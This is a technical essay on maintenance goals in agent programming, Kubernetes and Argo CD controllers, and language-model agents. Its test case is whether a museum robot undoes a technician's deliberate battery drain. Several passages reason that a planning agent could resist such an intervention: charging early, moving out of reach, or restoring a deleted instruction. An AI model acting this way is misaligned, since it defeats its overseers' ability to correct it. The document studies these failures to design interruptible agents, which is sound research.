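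Under (a), the technician unplugs the robot without a message. A forecast based on the robot's own plans does not include this, so the robot takes no precautions. Afterwards, each new forecast starts from the lower reading, so the robot may go to charge while it is still above 20%, as it could under the Mars rover semantics, and so undo the intervention sooner than a reactive robot would. If it has no patrol or other work planned, the forecast shows no consumption and the robot may stay where it is.

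Under the proactive condition of Wu and colleagues, it also matters where the technician puts the robot down. The condition requires the robot to have more charge than it needs to reach the charger, so carrying it further away can break the condition at once. For example, if the robot has enough charge for only 12 moves, the technician breaks the condition by putting it down more than 12 moves from the charger.

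| Distance from the charger | Condition | Can the robot get back? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 moves | Holds | Yes |
| 12 moves | Fails | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| 15 moves | Fails | No |

A technician who leaves the robot 15 moves away has put the repair out of its reach.

Lookahead over the agent's own actions neither predicts the unplugging nor reverses it. While the charge is above 20%, the program compares only the states that its own actions would produce, so it leaves out anything the technician might do. Once the technician has drained the battery to 15%, the condition is already false, and driving to the charger would lower the charge further. Read literally, the rule leaves the robot with no acceptable action, so it stays put and does not undo the intervention. This conclusion follows from the rule and is not a test result. If a programmer also gave the robot an ordinary goal to recharge,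 exempt from the lookahead, the robot would again undo the intervention.

A message that the battery is to stay low, option (b), has no effect on either robot unless the programmer has made the forecast or the lookahead take it into account. Suspending or dropping the goal, options (c) and (d), works on both, as long as the program removes the goal from its calculations. This also lets the technician drain the lookahead robot's battery by letting it patrol until it stops. While the goal is in force, the robot won't do this because it avoids any trip that would take it below 20%.

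### When the forecast includes the technician

So far the agent has not predicted the technician's intervention, but with a better predictor it could. If the program predicts the unplugging, it also predicts that the condition will fail, and a proactive goal is meant to prevent such failures. The agent might therefore act to stop the technician. This is an inference from how these methods work, since none of the experiments tested it.

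In the mildest case, the program only has to predict the intervention from the technician's schedule. Suppose the robot has 50% charge at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and its program has learned that the technician drains the battery from 5 p.m. at 40 percentage points an hour. The program predicts that the charge will fall below 20% soon after 5:45, adopts its preventive goal and charges the battery to 100% before the technician arrives. The battery then goes flat at 7:30 instead of 6:15.

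This robot can do little harm, because the programmer has fixed the preventive goal as charging. A program that searches over all its actions has more options. If it predicts that the technician will come to the hall at 5 p.m., a cleaning job on another floor at 4:55 may score better than staying, even though nothing in the program refers to avoiding people.

Whether this can happen depends on what the predictor covers.

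| Method | What the program predicts | Other agents in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of Duff and colleagues | The effects of its own goals and plans | None |
| Scheduler of Wu and colleagues | Its own actions, in various orders | None |
| Lookahead in GOAL | The results of its own next actions | None |
| CAMP-BDI | Its own plan, starting from the latest known state of the world | Teammates that have agreed to do part of the plan |
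| Scheduler of Yao and colleagues | Its own actions, in various orders | None |

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues use a wider kind of prediction in *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*. In their model, the agent picks an action and the environment then picks the result from a list of possibilities. The program looks for a strategy that achieves the agent's goals whatever the environment picks. A programmer can add "someone unplugs the robot" to that list, although the model has no separate technician.

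The agent has to be able to complete each goal in a finite number of steps, so a standing condition needs an end point, for example "keep the charge at or above 20% until the patrol is over". Suppose the museum has one charger in the open hall and another in a locked bay, and in the model, the technician can unplug the robot only in the hall. A strategy that relies on the hall charger can fail, but one that uses the locked bay may work every time. If so, the program can choose that strategy, and the robot would then charge where the technician can't reach it.

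If the model instead allows the technician to unplug the robot anywhere and drain it at will, no strategy can guarantee the condition, so the program does not adopt the goal. In this setting, the robot works to prevent the technician's intervention only when the technician's access is limited.

De Giacomo and colleagues also give each goal a priority. The program adopts a new goal only if the agent can achieve it together with all goals of higher priority. It then drops any lower-priority goals that have become impossible. Suppose the technician orders the robot to run its battery flat before the patrol is over. If the order ranks below the battery goal, the program rejects it. If the order ranks higher, the program accepts it and drops the battery goal. The program does not check who gave an order, so an operator's authority has to be reflected in the order's priority.

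The battery goal can also be dropped directly, and the program then computes a new strategy for the remaining goals. De Giacomo and colleagues note that computing a new strategy is not strictly necessary, since the old one still achieves the remaining goals, but a new one may be shorter. I consider this step essential for the technician, because a program that skipped it could keep following the old strategy, including its visits to the charger, after the battery goal had been dropped.

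A prediction that includes the technician can also help the technician. Yao and colleagues mention a 2022 scheduler by Michael Dann and others, in which an agent represents other agents' goals and considers how its actions affect them. The scheduler handles only achievement goals, but the technician's goal of a flat battery is one. If the museum's program gave that goal enough weight, the same forecast that leads one robot to charge on a Friday afternoon would lead another to stay away from the charger until the new cells were installed.

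## Commitments and user guidance: recording who may lift the condition

A maintenance goal belongs to a single agent, and neither Jadex nor the Mars rover semantics gives the goal a field for the person it serves. The program therefore cannot look up who is entitled to cancel it. Researchers have represented people in the program's data in two ways. A commitment records a promise between two parties and lets one release the other. User guidance lets a supervisor issue standing instructions that restrict the agent's choice of plans.

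### A promise with two parties

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, define a maintenance commitment as a promise by one agent, the debtor, to keep a condition true for another, the creditor. They write it as

S(x, y, l, m, d, f)

and give the example of a gardener who looks after a homeowner's lawn.

| Part | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Debtor | The gardener |
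| y | Creditor | The homeowner |
| l | Antecedent, which starts the duty | They have agreed a contract |
| m | Maintenance condition | The lawn is green |
| d | Discharge condition, which ends the duty as fulfilled | The contract has expired |
| f | Failure condition, which ends the duty as broken | The lawn is dead |

The relativised commitment in Jason ties a repair to a motive that the agent believes in, whereas this kind of commitment ties the repair to another party, the creditor. The debtor and the creditor must be different agents, so a robot cannot owe the upkeep of its battery to itself.

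Earlier researchers had written such promises as "always m", which a single brown patch would break. Telang and colleagues treat a brown lawn as part of the job. Their commitment has three states while it is in force:

- Conditional: the promise exists, but the antecedent is not yet true.
- Detached: the antecedent has come true, and the lawn is green.
- Sustain: the lawn has turned brown and the gardener has to restore it. When it is green again, the commitment goes back to Detached.

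A commitment to keep a lawn alive for the length of a contract can end in four ways. It is Satisfied when the contract runs out, Violated when the lawn dies, and Expired if the antecedent can no longer come true. It is Terminated if the creditor releases the debtor, which the creditor may do at any time while the commitment is in force.

The debtor can also cancel a commitment. Cancelling a Conditional commitment does no harm, but a gardener who cancels after the duty has begun violates the commitment. Cancellation and release both end the duty, but only a release shows that the creditor agreed.

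A release can cancel more than the creditor intended. Suppose the gardener has made the same owner two promises, one for a green lawn and one for a green lawn with blooming shrubs. If the owner releases the gardener from the first promise, the second ends too, because it would otherwise reinstate the duty to keep the lawn green. An owner who still wants the shrubs looked after needs a new promise that covers only them.

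### The aircraft engine

In Telang and colleagues' main example, an airline buys an engine from a manufacturer that also promises to keep it in running condition. The duty has no antecedent, so the commitment starts out Detached.

| Step | What happens | Upkeep commitment | Manufacturer's maintenance goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The airline promises to pay if the manufacturer supplies an engine and promises its upkeep | None | None |
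| 2 | The manufacturer does both | Detached | None |
| 3 and 4 | The manufacturer adopts and activates a maintenance goal | Detached | Inactive, then Monitoring |
| 5 | The airline pays | Detached | Monitoring |
| 6 | The engine breaks down | Sustain | Active |
| 7 and 8 | The manufacturer adopts and activates a recovery goal | Sustain | Active |
| 9 | The engine runs again | Detached | Monitoring |

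From step 6 on, the commitment and the goal change together because both depend on the engine, but they are separate records. Both companies hold a copy of the commitment, while the goal is private to the manufacturer. The airline can't inspect or drop the goal, and it can directly call off the upkeep only by releasing the manufacturer from the commitment.

The manufacturer also promises to pay a penalty if it violates the upkeep commitment. The airline promises to report any change in the engine's health and, if it fails to do so, to release the manufacturer from the upkeep commitment. A missed report does not end that commitment by itself, because the airline must still release the manufacturer.

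Suppose instead that the airline takes the engine apart to train its mechanics. The engine is no longer in running condition, so the commitment moves to Sustain and the manufacturer starts repairing it, although the airline is the creditor. Like the rover semantics, the rules do not depend on who made the condition fail. If the airline keeps taking the engine apart, the manufacturer may conclude that it cannot restore the engine. The commitment then ends as Violated, and the manufacturer owes a penalty even though the airline caused the failure.

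### What coherence guarantees

Telang and colleagues call an agent coherent if its beliefs, goals and commitments fit together. For example, while a commitment is Detached, the maintenance goals that support it should be in Monitoring. If no goal supports a commitment, the commitment should be over.

They prove that an agent that loses coherence later regains it. They also prove that a commitment does not stay in Sustain forever, provided the debtor gives up after a finite number of failed repairs. For several agents together, they prove that the agents create the goals and commitments needed to maintain a condition. These results rest on some strong assumptions:

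- Every achievement goal ends at some point, and no maintenance goal stays Active forever.
- No goal or commitment cycles between its states without end.
- The agents apply a particular set of reasoning rules.
- The agents have accurate sensors and consistent beliefs, and the debtor and creditor agree on the state of each commitment.

The assumption about cycling excludes an operator who keeps breaking the condition indefinitely. Telang and colleagues also do not model plans or physical actions, so the theorems concern only the agents' records, and an agent can be coherent even if its lawn is dead.

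The proof about regaining coherence covers one of five groups of requirements in full, and Telang and colleagues state that the others follow a similar pattern. The group that matters for a release links commitments to the maintenance goals that support them. One of its clauses pairs a commitment in Sustain with a goal in Monitoring, which appears to be a misprint because that goal is Active in the engine example. More importantly, no clause in this group requires a goal to end when its commitment does, so an agent could satisfy every clause with a released commitment and a goal that is still in force.

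### Does the goal end with the release?

Whether the agent stops depends on two sets of rules. Life-cycle rules are compulsory and determine how each action changes a goal or commitment. Practical rules are optional, and the programmer chooses which ones an agent has.

The life-cycle rule for release changes only the commitment. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019), an earlier article on achievement goals, states in the rule itself that actions on commitments leave goals unchanged. After a release, the manufacturer no longer owes the airline anything, but it still has the goal of keeping the engine running.

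The practical rule m-terminate is meant to end every maintenance goal that supports a commitment once the commitment has expired or the creditor has released the debtor, unless the goal also supports another commitment. As printed, the rule cannot work, because Telang and colleagues define "supports" only for commitments that are Conditional, Detached or in Sustain. Once the creditor has released the debtor, the commitment is Terminated, so by definition no goal supports it and there is nothing for the rule to end.

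The rule for ending a recovery goal has the same gap. It searches for the achievement goals supporting a maintenance goal only after that maintenance goal has ended, when by definition no goals support it. A programmer can repair both rules by storing the list of supporting goals before any goal ends.

An older version, in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014), has a different weakness. It lets the debtor drop the goal after a release only if the goal is in Monitoring, so a debtor in the middle of a repair finishes the repair first.

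The choice of rule leads to quite different results for the museum robot. Suppose the robot has promised the technician to keep its charge at or above 20%, and the technician then releases it from that promise.

| Practical rule | Release at 60%, with the battery running down | Release at 15%, on the way to the charger |
|---|---|---|
| None | The robot charges once it falls below 20% | The robot charges |
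| 2014 rule | The robot drops the goal and the battery runs flat | The robot charges to at least 20%, then drops the goal |
| 2023 rules as printed | The robot charges once it falls below 20% | The robot charges |
| 2023 rules with the stored list | The robot ends the goal and the battery runs flat | The robot ends the goal and the trip, and the battery runs flat |

These results follow from the published rules, not from a test. Under those rules, a maintenance goal can remain after the promise that created it has ended, so a technician who has released the robot properly may still find it on the charger.

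### Instructions that filter an agent's plans

User guidance restricts how the agent may pursue a goal without changing the goal. *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes two kinds. Guidance on adjustable autonomy determines how much the agent may decide without a person. Strategy preferences are recommendations on how it should carry out its tasks, such as using helicopters for surveys on the west coast.

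In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) built guidance into agents based on PRS and applied it to a simulated disaster-relief force of trucks and helicopters. Each strategy preference pairs a context in which the instruction applies with a description of the plans it recommends. The context can refer to the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. Programmers label each plan with features such as "adopt", "delay" or "ignore", so the supervisor can refer to a class of plans without knowing the code.

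In the basic version of guidance, the program discards any plan that violates an instruction whose context matches the current situation, then chooses as usual among the remaining plans whose preconditions hold.

For example, a supervisor tells the agents to take on any medical emergency involving more than five people. When such a task arrives, the program discards the plan to ignore it. A free vehicle responds at once, and a busy one can put the task on its waiting list.

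More recent work has extended the idea, with *APIA* (2021) adding policies on permitted and obligatory actions to a BDI architecture.

### When instructions conflict

Instructions can contradict each other. One may recommend a plan that another forbids, two may recommend different plans when the agent can carry out only one, or two may assign different vehicles to the same role. The program can easily detect such a conflict because the instructions are incompatible for the same goal at the same moment. In the basic version, the agent would discard every plan and do nothing.

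Some conflicts appear only later, for instance when two acceptable plans turn out to need the same resource. Myers and Morley consider these hard to detect in advance and do not address them.

To resolve a direct contradiction, they give each instruction a weight and score each plan p:

score(p) = total weight of the instructions p satisfies − total weight of those it violates

The agent prefers the plan with the highest score. Suppose the curator has told the museum robot to charge whenever its battery is low, with a weight of 5, and the technician has told it not to charge during a service, with a weight of 8. If the battery is low during a service, driving to the charger scores 5 − 8 = −3 and staying put scores 8 − 5 = 3, so the robot stays.

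If the curator adds an instruction with a weight of 4 to be ready for cleaning at opening time, which charging satisfies and staying put violates, then charging scores 9 − 8 = 1 and staying scores 8 − 9 = −1, so the robot now charges. Several weaker instructions can together outweigh a stronger one, so the technician's weight would have to exceed the combined weight of all the opposing instructions.

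Scoring weakens a prohibition in another way. Under the basic version, "do not charge" removes the charging plan, but with scoring it only lowers that plan's score. Myers and Morley set no minimum score, so if driving to the charger is the robot's only plan for a low battery, it will presumably carry out that plan however low the score. The programmer needs to supply a higher-scoring alternative, such as "stay put and report".

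The agent's current work may also prevent it from following an instruction. For example, the supervisor may want an immediate response to an emergency while the truck is busy with a survey. Myers and Morley let the program combine the blocked plan with another that pauses or ends the survey. The combined plan includes clean-up, so a truck loaded with supplies might first leave them at a depot.

Myers and Morley's program considers this only if the current task is not nearly finished, the new task has at least the same priority, and at least one instruction in force recommends the combined plan. They report no measurements of how well the method works.

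In a museum, the same technique could undo more of the technician's work. If the technician has switched off the charger, one precondition of the charging plan, that the charger has power, is unmet. If the programmer has supplied a plan for restoring power, the robot could use it to switch the charger back on. The disaster-relief agents had no such plan, since their extra plans only freed a vehicle.

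### The battery test with the technician as creditor

In this example, the robot is the debtor and the technician is the creditor. The maintenance condition is a charge of at least 20%, the discharge condition is that the museum has retired the robot, and the failure condition is a flat battery. The following results assume that the robot uses the programmer's repaired version of the 2023 rules.

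Under (a), the technician unplugs the robot without sending a message. Once the charge falls below 20%, the commitment moves to Sustain, the goal becomes Active and the robot goes to charge. If the technician has also switched off the chargers, the battery runs flat and the commitment ends as Violated. The technician gets the empty battery, but the robot has broken its commitment, which no longer covers the new cells.

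Option (b) works if the program treats the technician's message as a release. The commitment is then Terminated, the robot ends its goal, and the battery runs flat without a breach. But the technician cannot restore the commitment afterwards, because only a debtor can create one. The programmer has to add a rule that makes the robot, as the debtor, create a new commitment once it has new cells.

Option (c), suspending the goal, has no direct equivalent because Telang and colleagues removed the suspended state. In *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith explain that a goal or commitment counts as suspended while the agent chooses no practical rule for it. Only the robot can therefore suspend its commitment, though the technician can release the robot from it.

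Dropping the goal, option (d), leaves the commitment in force, and under a practical rule a debtor adopts a new maintenance goal if a Detached commitment lacks one. If the technician drops the goal at 60%, the robot adopts a replacement and charges when the battery gets low. If the technician drops it at 15%, the commitment is in Sustain, so the rule does not apply and the battery runs down. If the technician then changes the cells before the battery is completely flat, the commitment returns to Detached and the robot adopts a new goal. A technician who drops the goal early therefore also has to release the robot from the commitment.

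With guidance, the technician would instead instruct the robot not to charge during the service. The robot keeps its battery goal but either has no acceptable plan for it or prefers to stay put. When the technician withdraws the instruction, the robot can charge again, provided the program has kept the goal.

### The battery test with someone else as creditor

Now suppose the robot has made its promise to the curator. Unplugging it has the same result as before, because the robot responds to a low battery in the same way whoever the creditor is. But the technician's message no longer works, because only the creditor can release the robot. The technician has to ask the curator to do it.

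This protects the curator from a technician who empties the battery just before an event, but it is inconvenient if the curator is on holiday. Telang and colleagues leave out the transfer of commitments in their 2019 article, so their rules do not let the curator hand the promise over to the technician for a day.

If the robot has made the same promise to both people, each can release it only from their own commitment. After the technician's release, the goal still supports the promise to the curator, and m-terminate leaves the goal in place. The robot charges, this time because the curator, who is entitled to a charged battery, has not released it from that promise.

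In user guidance, an instruction has a context, a recommendation and a weight, but no field for the person who issued it. The curator's instruction can outweigh the technician's, but the program cannot determine whether either person had the right to decide. A museum that wants the technician's instruction to prevail during a service has to express that authority as a weight.

### Breaking the condition is not a release

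Unplugging the robot changes its charge but doesn't release it from its commitment, which a creditor can do without touching the charge. Telang and colleagues have separate rules for changes in belief and for actions by the debtor or creditor. A falling battery reading can therefore move a commitment to Sustain or Violated, but it never counts as a release, even if the creditor pulled the plug. User guidance doesn't change this, because unplugging the robot isn't an instruction.

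The museum can, however, agree in advance on what it means to unplug the robot. The context of an instruction can include the robot's location, so a supervisor could tell the robot not to charge while it is unplugged in the workshop. If the technician then unplugged it there without saying anything, it would stay where it was, but if he unplugged it in the exhibition hall, it would drive back to the charger.

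A programmer can do something similar with a commitment by making "the robot is in the workshop" a discharge condition, but the first visit would then end the commitment for good. The instruction applies only while the robot is in the workshop, though it would also let a robot left there unplugged by mistake run flat. A supervisor could instead use guidance on autonomy to require the robot to ask before it charges, which would give the technician a chance to explain.

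## Kubernetes and Argo CD: manual changes reversed in working infrastructure

Administrators of computer clusters deal with the same repair rule as the museum technician in the invented example. They declare how many copies of a program should run, and Kubernetes restores that number whenever the actual count differs. Argo CD, a tool that runs on top of Kubernetes, keeps the cluster consistent with a set of files.

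Like a reactive maintenance goal, Kubernetes and Argo CD compare the actual state with the desired state and start a repair when the two differ. However, neither is a BDI language, and their programs have no beliefs, intentions or library of plans to choose from. Fussell (2026) points out in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question* that this kind of control loop cannot choose a novel next action, because a developer has written its logic.

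### The control loop

Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains the design with a thermostat. The setting on the dial is the desired state, the room temperature is the current state, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off to bring the current state closer to the desired state.

Each Kubernetes object has a `spec`, where people or programs set the state they want. A program called a controller reads the `spec`, compares it with the cluster and requests changes if the two differ. It repeats this check, so the repair is level-triggered.

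Kubernetes has many small controllers, most of which manage one kind of object each. One of them keeps a set number of Pods running, where a Pod is roughly one copy of a program. The administrator declares that number in an object called a ReplicaSet, along with a label that identifies the Pods to count.

Suppose the administrator has declared three copies, and three are running. The rows below are in chronological order, and each repair finishes before the next action begins.

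| What the administrator does | Declared | Running with the right label | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a Pod | 3 | 2 | Starts one |
| Changes the declared number to 2 | 2 | 3 | Deletes one |
| Deletes a Pod | 2 | 1 | Starts one |
| Adds a matching Pod by hand | 2 | 3 | Deletes one |
| Changes the label on a Pod | 2 | 1 | Starts one |

In the first two rows, the same administrator may want two copies instead of three, but the controller reverses the first action and carries out the second. The administrator's rank makes no difference, because the controller only compares the two numbers. According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the controller replaces Pods that disappear "for any reason", including a machine failure.

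The last row describes a useful compromise. The relabelled Pod keeps running, but the controller no longer counts it, so an engineer can examine the faulty copy while a replacement does its work. The museum could do something similar by sending a second robot to clean while the technician works on the first.

Removing one particular Pod without having it replaced is harder. If an administrator deletes the Pod, the controller creates another, and if the administrator lowers the declared number of Pods, the controller selects which one to delete. The administrator can give the unwanted Pod a low "deletion cost" before lowering the number, but this is only a preference. The controller first removes any Pods that are still waiting for a machine, and Kubernetes does not guarantee the order of deletion.

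Deleting the ReplicaSet itself corresponds to dropping the maintenance goal. By default, this also deletes its Pods, but with the option `--cascade=orphan` they keep running and nothing replaces them if they fail. If someone later creates a ReplicaSet with the same selector, it adopts the old Pods and the repairs resume.

### Argo CD and the declaration in Git

Most administrators declare the replica count one level up, in a Deployment, an object that manages ReplicaSets for them. Argo CD adds another level by treating files in Git, a system for storing successive versions of files, as the desired state. It checks the state of the cluster, including the `spec`, against those files. A change that Kubernetes accepts as a new declaration can therefore be a deviation for Argo CD.

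Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* explains that automated sync, which applies the files to the cluster, does not respond to changes in the live cluster by default. It responds only if someone has also turned on an option called self-heal. For example, if the files declare three copies and the administrator reduces the live number to two, automated sync without self-heal does not respond to the change.

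| What the administrator does | Self-heal off | Self-heal on |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a Pod | Kubernetes replaces it | Kubernetes replaces it |
| Lowers the number in the cluster | Two copies run until the next sync | Argo CD restores the number to three |
| Lowers the number in Git | Two copies run after the next sync | Two copies run after the next sync |

Without self-heal, Argo CD normally syncs once for each new version of the files. A manual change may then last for weeks and vanish when a colleague commits something unrelated. If an application draws on several sources, a change in any of them can trigger a sync, so Argo CD's developers suggest disabling automated sync in such cases.

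With self-heal on, the change lasts a few seconds. The user guide gives a default delay of 5 seconds. Argo CD's *argocd-application-controller Command Reference* lists no default for that setting and instead describes a delay that starts at 2 seconds and triples after each attempt, up to 300 seconds. Because the two pages disagree, an administrator who needs to know how long a manual change will last would have to test it on the installed version.

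Automated sync also blocks a common emergency measure, Argo CD's rollback command, which returns an application to an earlier version. An administrator can instead restore the old version in Git and wait for Argo CD to detect it. By default, Argo CD checks for new versions every two to three minutes.

### When the declaration is wrong

The rover reverses an operator's mistake when it drives back into radio range. Argo CD's self-heal can likewise reverse a mistake made in the cluster, but if the mistake is in the declaration, the software carries it out.

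InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes such a case at the company. The company's files came to contain two definitions for the same object name. Argo CD applied the last one listed and replaced the existing object, which was the core workload of the company's cloud database. This triggered the deletion of an entire production environment.

In Blended Labs' *How I took down prod*, an AI coding agent made a mistaken change. Flux, another tool that applies declarations from Git, applied it before the engineers could stop it. They reverted the change in Git and recovered within ten minutes because Flux applied the revert automatically too.

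A repair can also fail because it copies from a faulty source. Facebook had a system that replaced invalid configuration values in a temporary store with values from a permanent one (Facebook, 2010). Engineers changed the permanent copy of one value to something the system treated as invalid. Every client then tried to fix the value, but no attempt could succeed because the permanent store supplied the same invalid value. This caused the company's worst outage in over four years.

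Argo CD guards against one mistake of this type. An administrator can let it delete objects that are no longer in Git, but even then, by default, it does not delete everything when the files declare nothing. An empty declaration is far more likely to be an accident than a decision. Few other mistakes are as easy to recognise from the declaration alone.

### Who manages each field

Jason labels each belief with its source, and Kubernetes keeps a similar record for the fields of an object. According to *Server-Side Apply* in the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, this record, `managedFields`, lists which manager is responsible for which fields, with the type and time of the operation. A manager can be a person's command-line tool or a controller.

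Strimzi (2026), a project for running the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, demonstrates this with annotations, which are short notes attached to an object. Its controller, `strimzi-kafka-operator`, manages one annotation, and a second manager, `different-agent`, then adds another to the same object. Kubernetes tracks the annotations separately, so both managers can work on the object without overwriting each other's annotations.

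A conflict arises when two managers try to set the same field to different values. Suppose a controller manages a field with the value 3 and an administrator wants to change it to 2. The outcome depends on the kind of request the administrator sends.

| Request | Value afterwards | Manager afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 3, and Kubernetes reports a conflict | The controller |
| Apply with force | 2 | The administrator |
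| Ordinary update | 2, with no conflict reported | The administrator |

After a refusal, the administrator can also leave the field out of the next request, which gives up any claim to it, or submit the value 3 and become a joint manager.

The refusal usefully warns someone who is about to undo a colleague's work, but it does much less to protect an administrator from a controller. Kubernetes' developers strongly recommend that controllers always force their changes to the objects they manage, since a controller may have no way to resolve a conflict. If the controller in the example follows this advice, its next request changes the value back to 3.

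Force also removes the field from every other manager's entry. After the reversal, `managedFields` lists the controller as the manager and no longer shows that the administrator ever set the value to 2, because it records only who currently manages each field. A deleted Pod leaves even less of a record, since `managedFields` is part of the object and is deleted with it. An administrator who deletes a Pod is much like the technician who pulls a plug.

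The names are also weak evidence of who made a change, because whoever sends the request supplies the name, and anyone who may change the object could have typed `different-agent`. The standard command-line tool uses "kubectl" unless told otherwise, so two administrators who keep the default count as one manager and can overwrite each other's changes without a conflict. The record contains no reason for the change and no indication of whose decision should prevail.

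Software in daily use, such as Kubernetes, can record who set a value and check that record before overwriting it. A museum could use the same technique for its robot's charging threshold, but the check protects the technician's setting only if the robot's program cannot override a refusal to overwrite it.

### Handing a field from a person to a program

An autoscaler is a controller that adjusts the number of copies to the workload. If an administrator has declared three copies and then turns on an autoscaler, the declaration and the autoscaler both set the number. The administrator should therefore stop declaring it, but only after the autoscaler has written its own number. Removing the declared number earlier makes Kubernetes fall back on the default of one copy, which may be too few for the traffic.

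The simplest solution in Kubernetes' documentation is to leave the replica count of 3 in place until a conflict appears. The conflict means the autoscaler has taken over, so the administrator can safely remove the count. An administrator who doesn't want to wait can instead declare the count again under a temporary manager name, which keeps it at 3 until the autoscaler changes it.

Without a handover, the two sides can keep reversing each other's changes. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes an autoscaler that required at least two copies of an application while Argo CD's self-heal reset the number to one, so the cluster kept starting and ending Pods. In *When Kubernetes controllers fight over replicas* (2026), a similar conflict removed and recreated a production service every six minutes, which looked in the logs like repeated crashes. An administrator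 whose manual changes keep disappearing could easily misread the cause in the same way.

### Pausing a controller

*Incident Response*, from the software-hosting company GitLab, warns that Flux can undo ad-hoc fixes and so prevent engineers from containing an incident. It advises them to suspend Flux for the affected service, make the fix, and then resume Flux. Since Flux will then restore the declared state, engineers also need to add any lasting fix to the declaration before they resume it.

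Suspending Flux leaves other controllers running. GitLab's instructions mention one that sets how much memory each Pod gets and may interfere with the fix. An engineer has to know every program that writes to the field they are changing.

Kubernetes has its own pause command, but it applies only to Deployments and holds back only rollouts, the gradual replacement of Pods that Kubernetes starts when someone edits their template. An older copy of the Kubernetes manual states that controllers will not reconcile a paused object. The example in Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout pause* (2015) is more exact, stating that the existing state continues to function and new updates have no effect during the pause. The Deployment's ReplicaSet still has a declared number of Pods to maintain, so if an administrator pauses the Deployment and deletes a Pod, the ReplicaSet's controller should replace it as before.

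Pausing automation is also useful before anyone understands the problem. *When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline* (Barros and Henschel, 2023) gives a timeline of an outage at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A bug in a deployment tool had connected one component of the cluster to a test environment, and automation that could delete projects removed websites. The engineers pushed the faulty change at 14:44 and disabled their custom controllers at 15:25. They did not understand the full extent of the damage until 16:40, and recovery took until the next afternoon. One lesson they drew was that being able to pause automation helps.

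A colleague who doesn't know about a pause may switch the repairs back on. GitLab's engineers also use Chef, a tool that keeps individual machines in a declared configuration. GitLab's *Disable Chef runs on a VM* describes a script that turns Chef off and stores the time, the person's name and an optional reason. Anyone who then tries to run Chef on that machine sees this information first. If the pause will last more than 12 hours, the engineers also need to open an issue, a tracked record of the work. The script comes closer to what the technician needs than `managedFields` does, because it records the decision to stop the repairs and shows it to anyone about to restart them.

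In Argo CD, an administrator can turn off automated sync by setting the `enabled` field to false. Many installations generate their applications from a shared template, called an ApplicationSet. For those applications, according to Argo CD's documentation, editing the sync setting on the application itself has no effect, so automated sync stays on. The administrator has to change the setting in the ApplicationSet, where it is declared.

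That failure requires only a second program that controls the setting, not planning by the software. Pausing the right controller is dependable partly because the controller has no other way to act. A ReplicaSet's controller can create and delete Pods, but it cannot predict a pause and create extra Pods beforehand. A planning agent with a wide enough choice of actions might do the equivalent, like the robot that charges before the technician arrives. Experience with Kubernetes is therefore no evidence that a pause would be as dependable for an agent that plans.

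## Language-model agents with standing tasks

A Kubernetes controller can only do what its developer programmed, such as starting a Pod when too few are running. An agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, has no such fixed response. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt containing instructions and the latest readings, and the model generates the next action, such as a command to drive to the charger.

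Suppose the museum robot works this way, and its prompt includes a gauge reading of 19%, a note that someone unplugged it at 17:02 and a calendar entry for a battery service at 17:00. Even if no programmer wrote a "service mode", the model may infer that the technician unplugged the robot on purpose and leave the battery alone, as a human colleague would.

But nothing guarantees it. The calendar entry may be missing from the prompt, or the model may mistake a visitor's stumble over the cable for the start of the service. It may also infer the technician's purpose correctly and charge anyway, because its instructions set a minimum of 20% and include no exceptions. A programmer can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do at 19%, but has to test a model by running it many times, and rewording the prompt may change the result.

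### A goal object and a line of text

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, describe how standing tasks run in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that stay switched on. There are two mechanisms:

- A heartbeat is a periodic check. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw prompts the model to follow a checklist stored in a file and to deal with anything that needs attention.
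- A cron job is a task scheduled for a particular time. It can run in a separate session from the agent's main conversation.

If the checklist contains the line "keep the battery at or above 20%", the result resembles level-triggered maintenance, because the model reads the line and the gauge at every heartbeat. However, the line is only text, so it has no state such as Monitoring or Suspended, and no command acts on it.

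A message to the model is also less durable than a belief in a BDI program. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with older knowledge-based systems, which had a "Tell" operation for adding a fact to a permanent store that language models lack. If a user tells the model that Google has a new chief executive, it can use that fact in the current session, but the next user's session starts without it.

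OpenClaw partly makes up for this with memory files. Before compressing a long conversation, it also prompts the agent to save important information. An instruction such as "leave the battery low until Friday" may therefore persist only if the model writes it down, and a cron job in a separate session might never receive it.

The battery test comes out differently for the two designs. The right-hand column follows from how OpenClaw works and is not a test result.

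| | Goal object, as in the Mars rover semantics | Line in a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unplugging without a message | The robot charges | Depends on what the model infers |
| (b) Message that the battery is to stay low | No effect without an extra rule | Can work with no extra rule, while the message is still in the prompt |
| (c) Suspending the goal | The goal stays suspended until the agent resumes it | The technician writes "paused" beside the line, and the model interprets the note |
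| (d) Dropping the goal | The program discards the goal | The technician deletes the line, but copies may remain in memory files or cron jobs |

A language model thus makes informal interventions more likely to succeed and formal ones less dependable. In OpenClaw the agent can also edit its own instruction files, so it could restore a deleted line. To be certain, a technician could switch off heartbeats and cron jobs, but that would also stop the robot's other standing tasks.

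### What a task record needs

Many frameworks for language-model agents store tasks outside the prompt. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) argue that a stored task is a commitment only if the running system also records why it is still active and which event authorises the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. The reason corresponds to the motivation in Jason's commitment patterns, and the authorising event could be a creditor's release.

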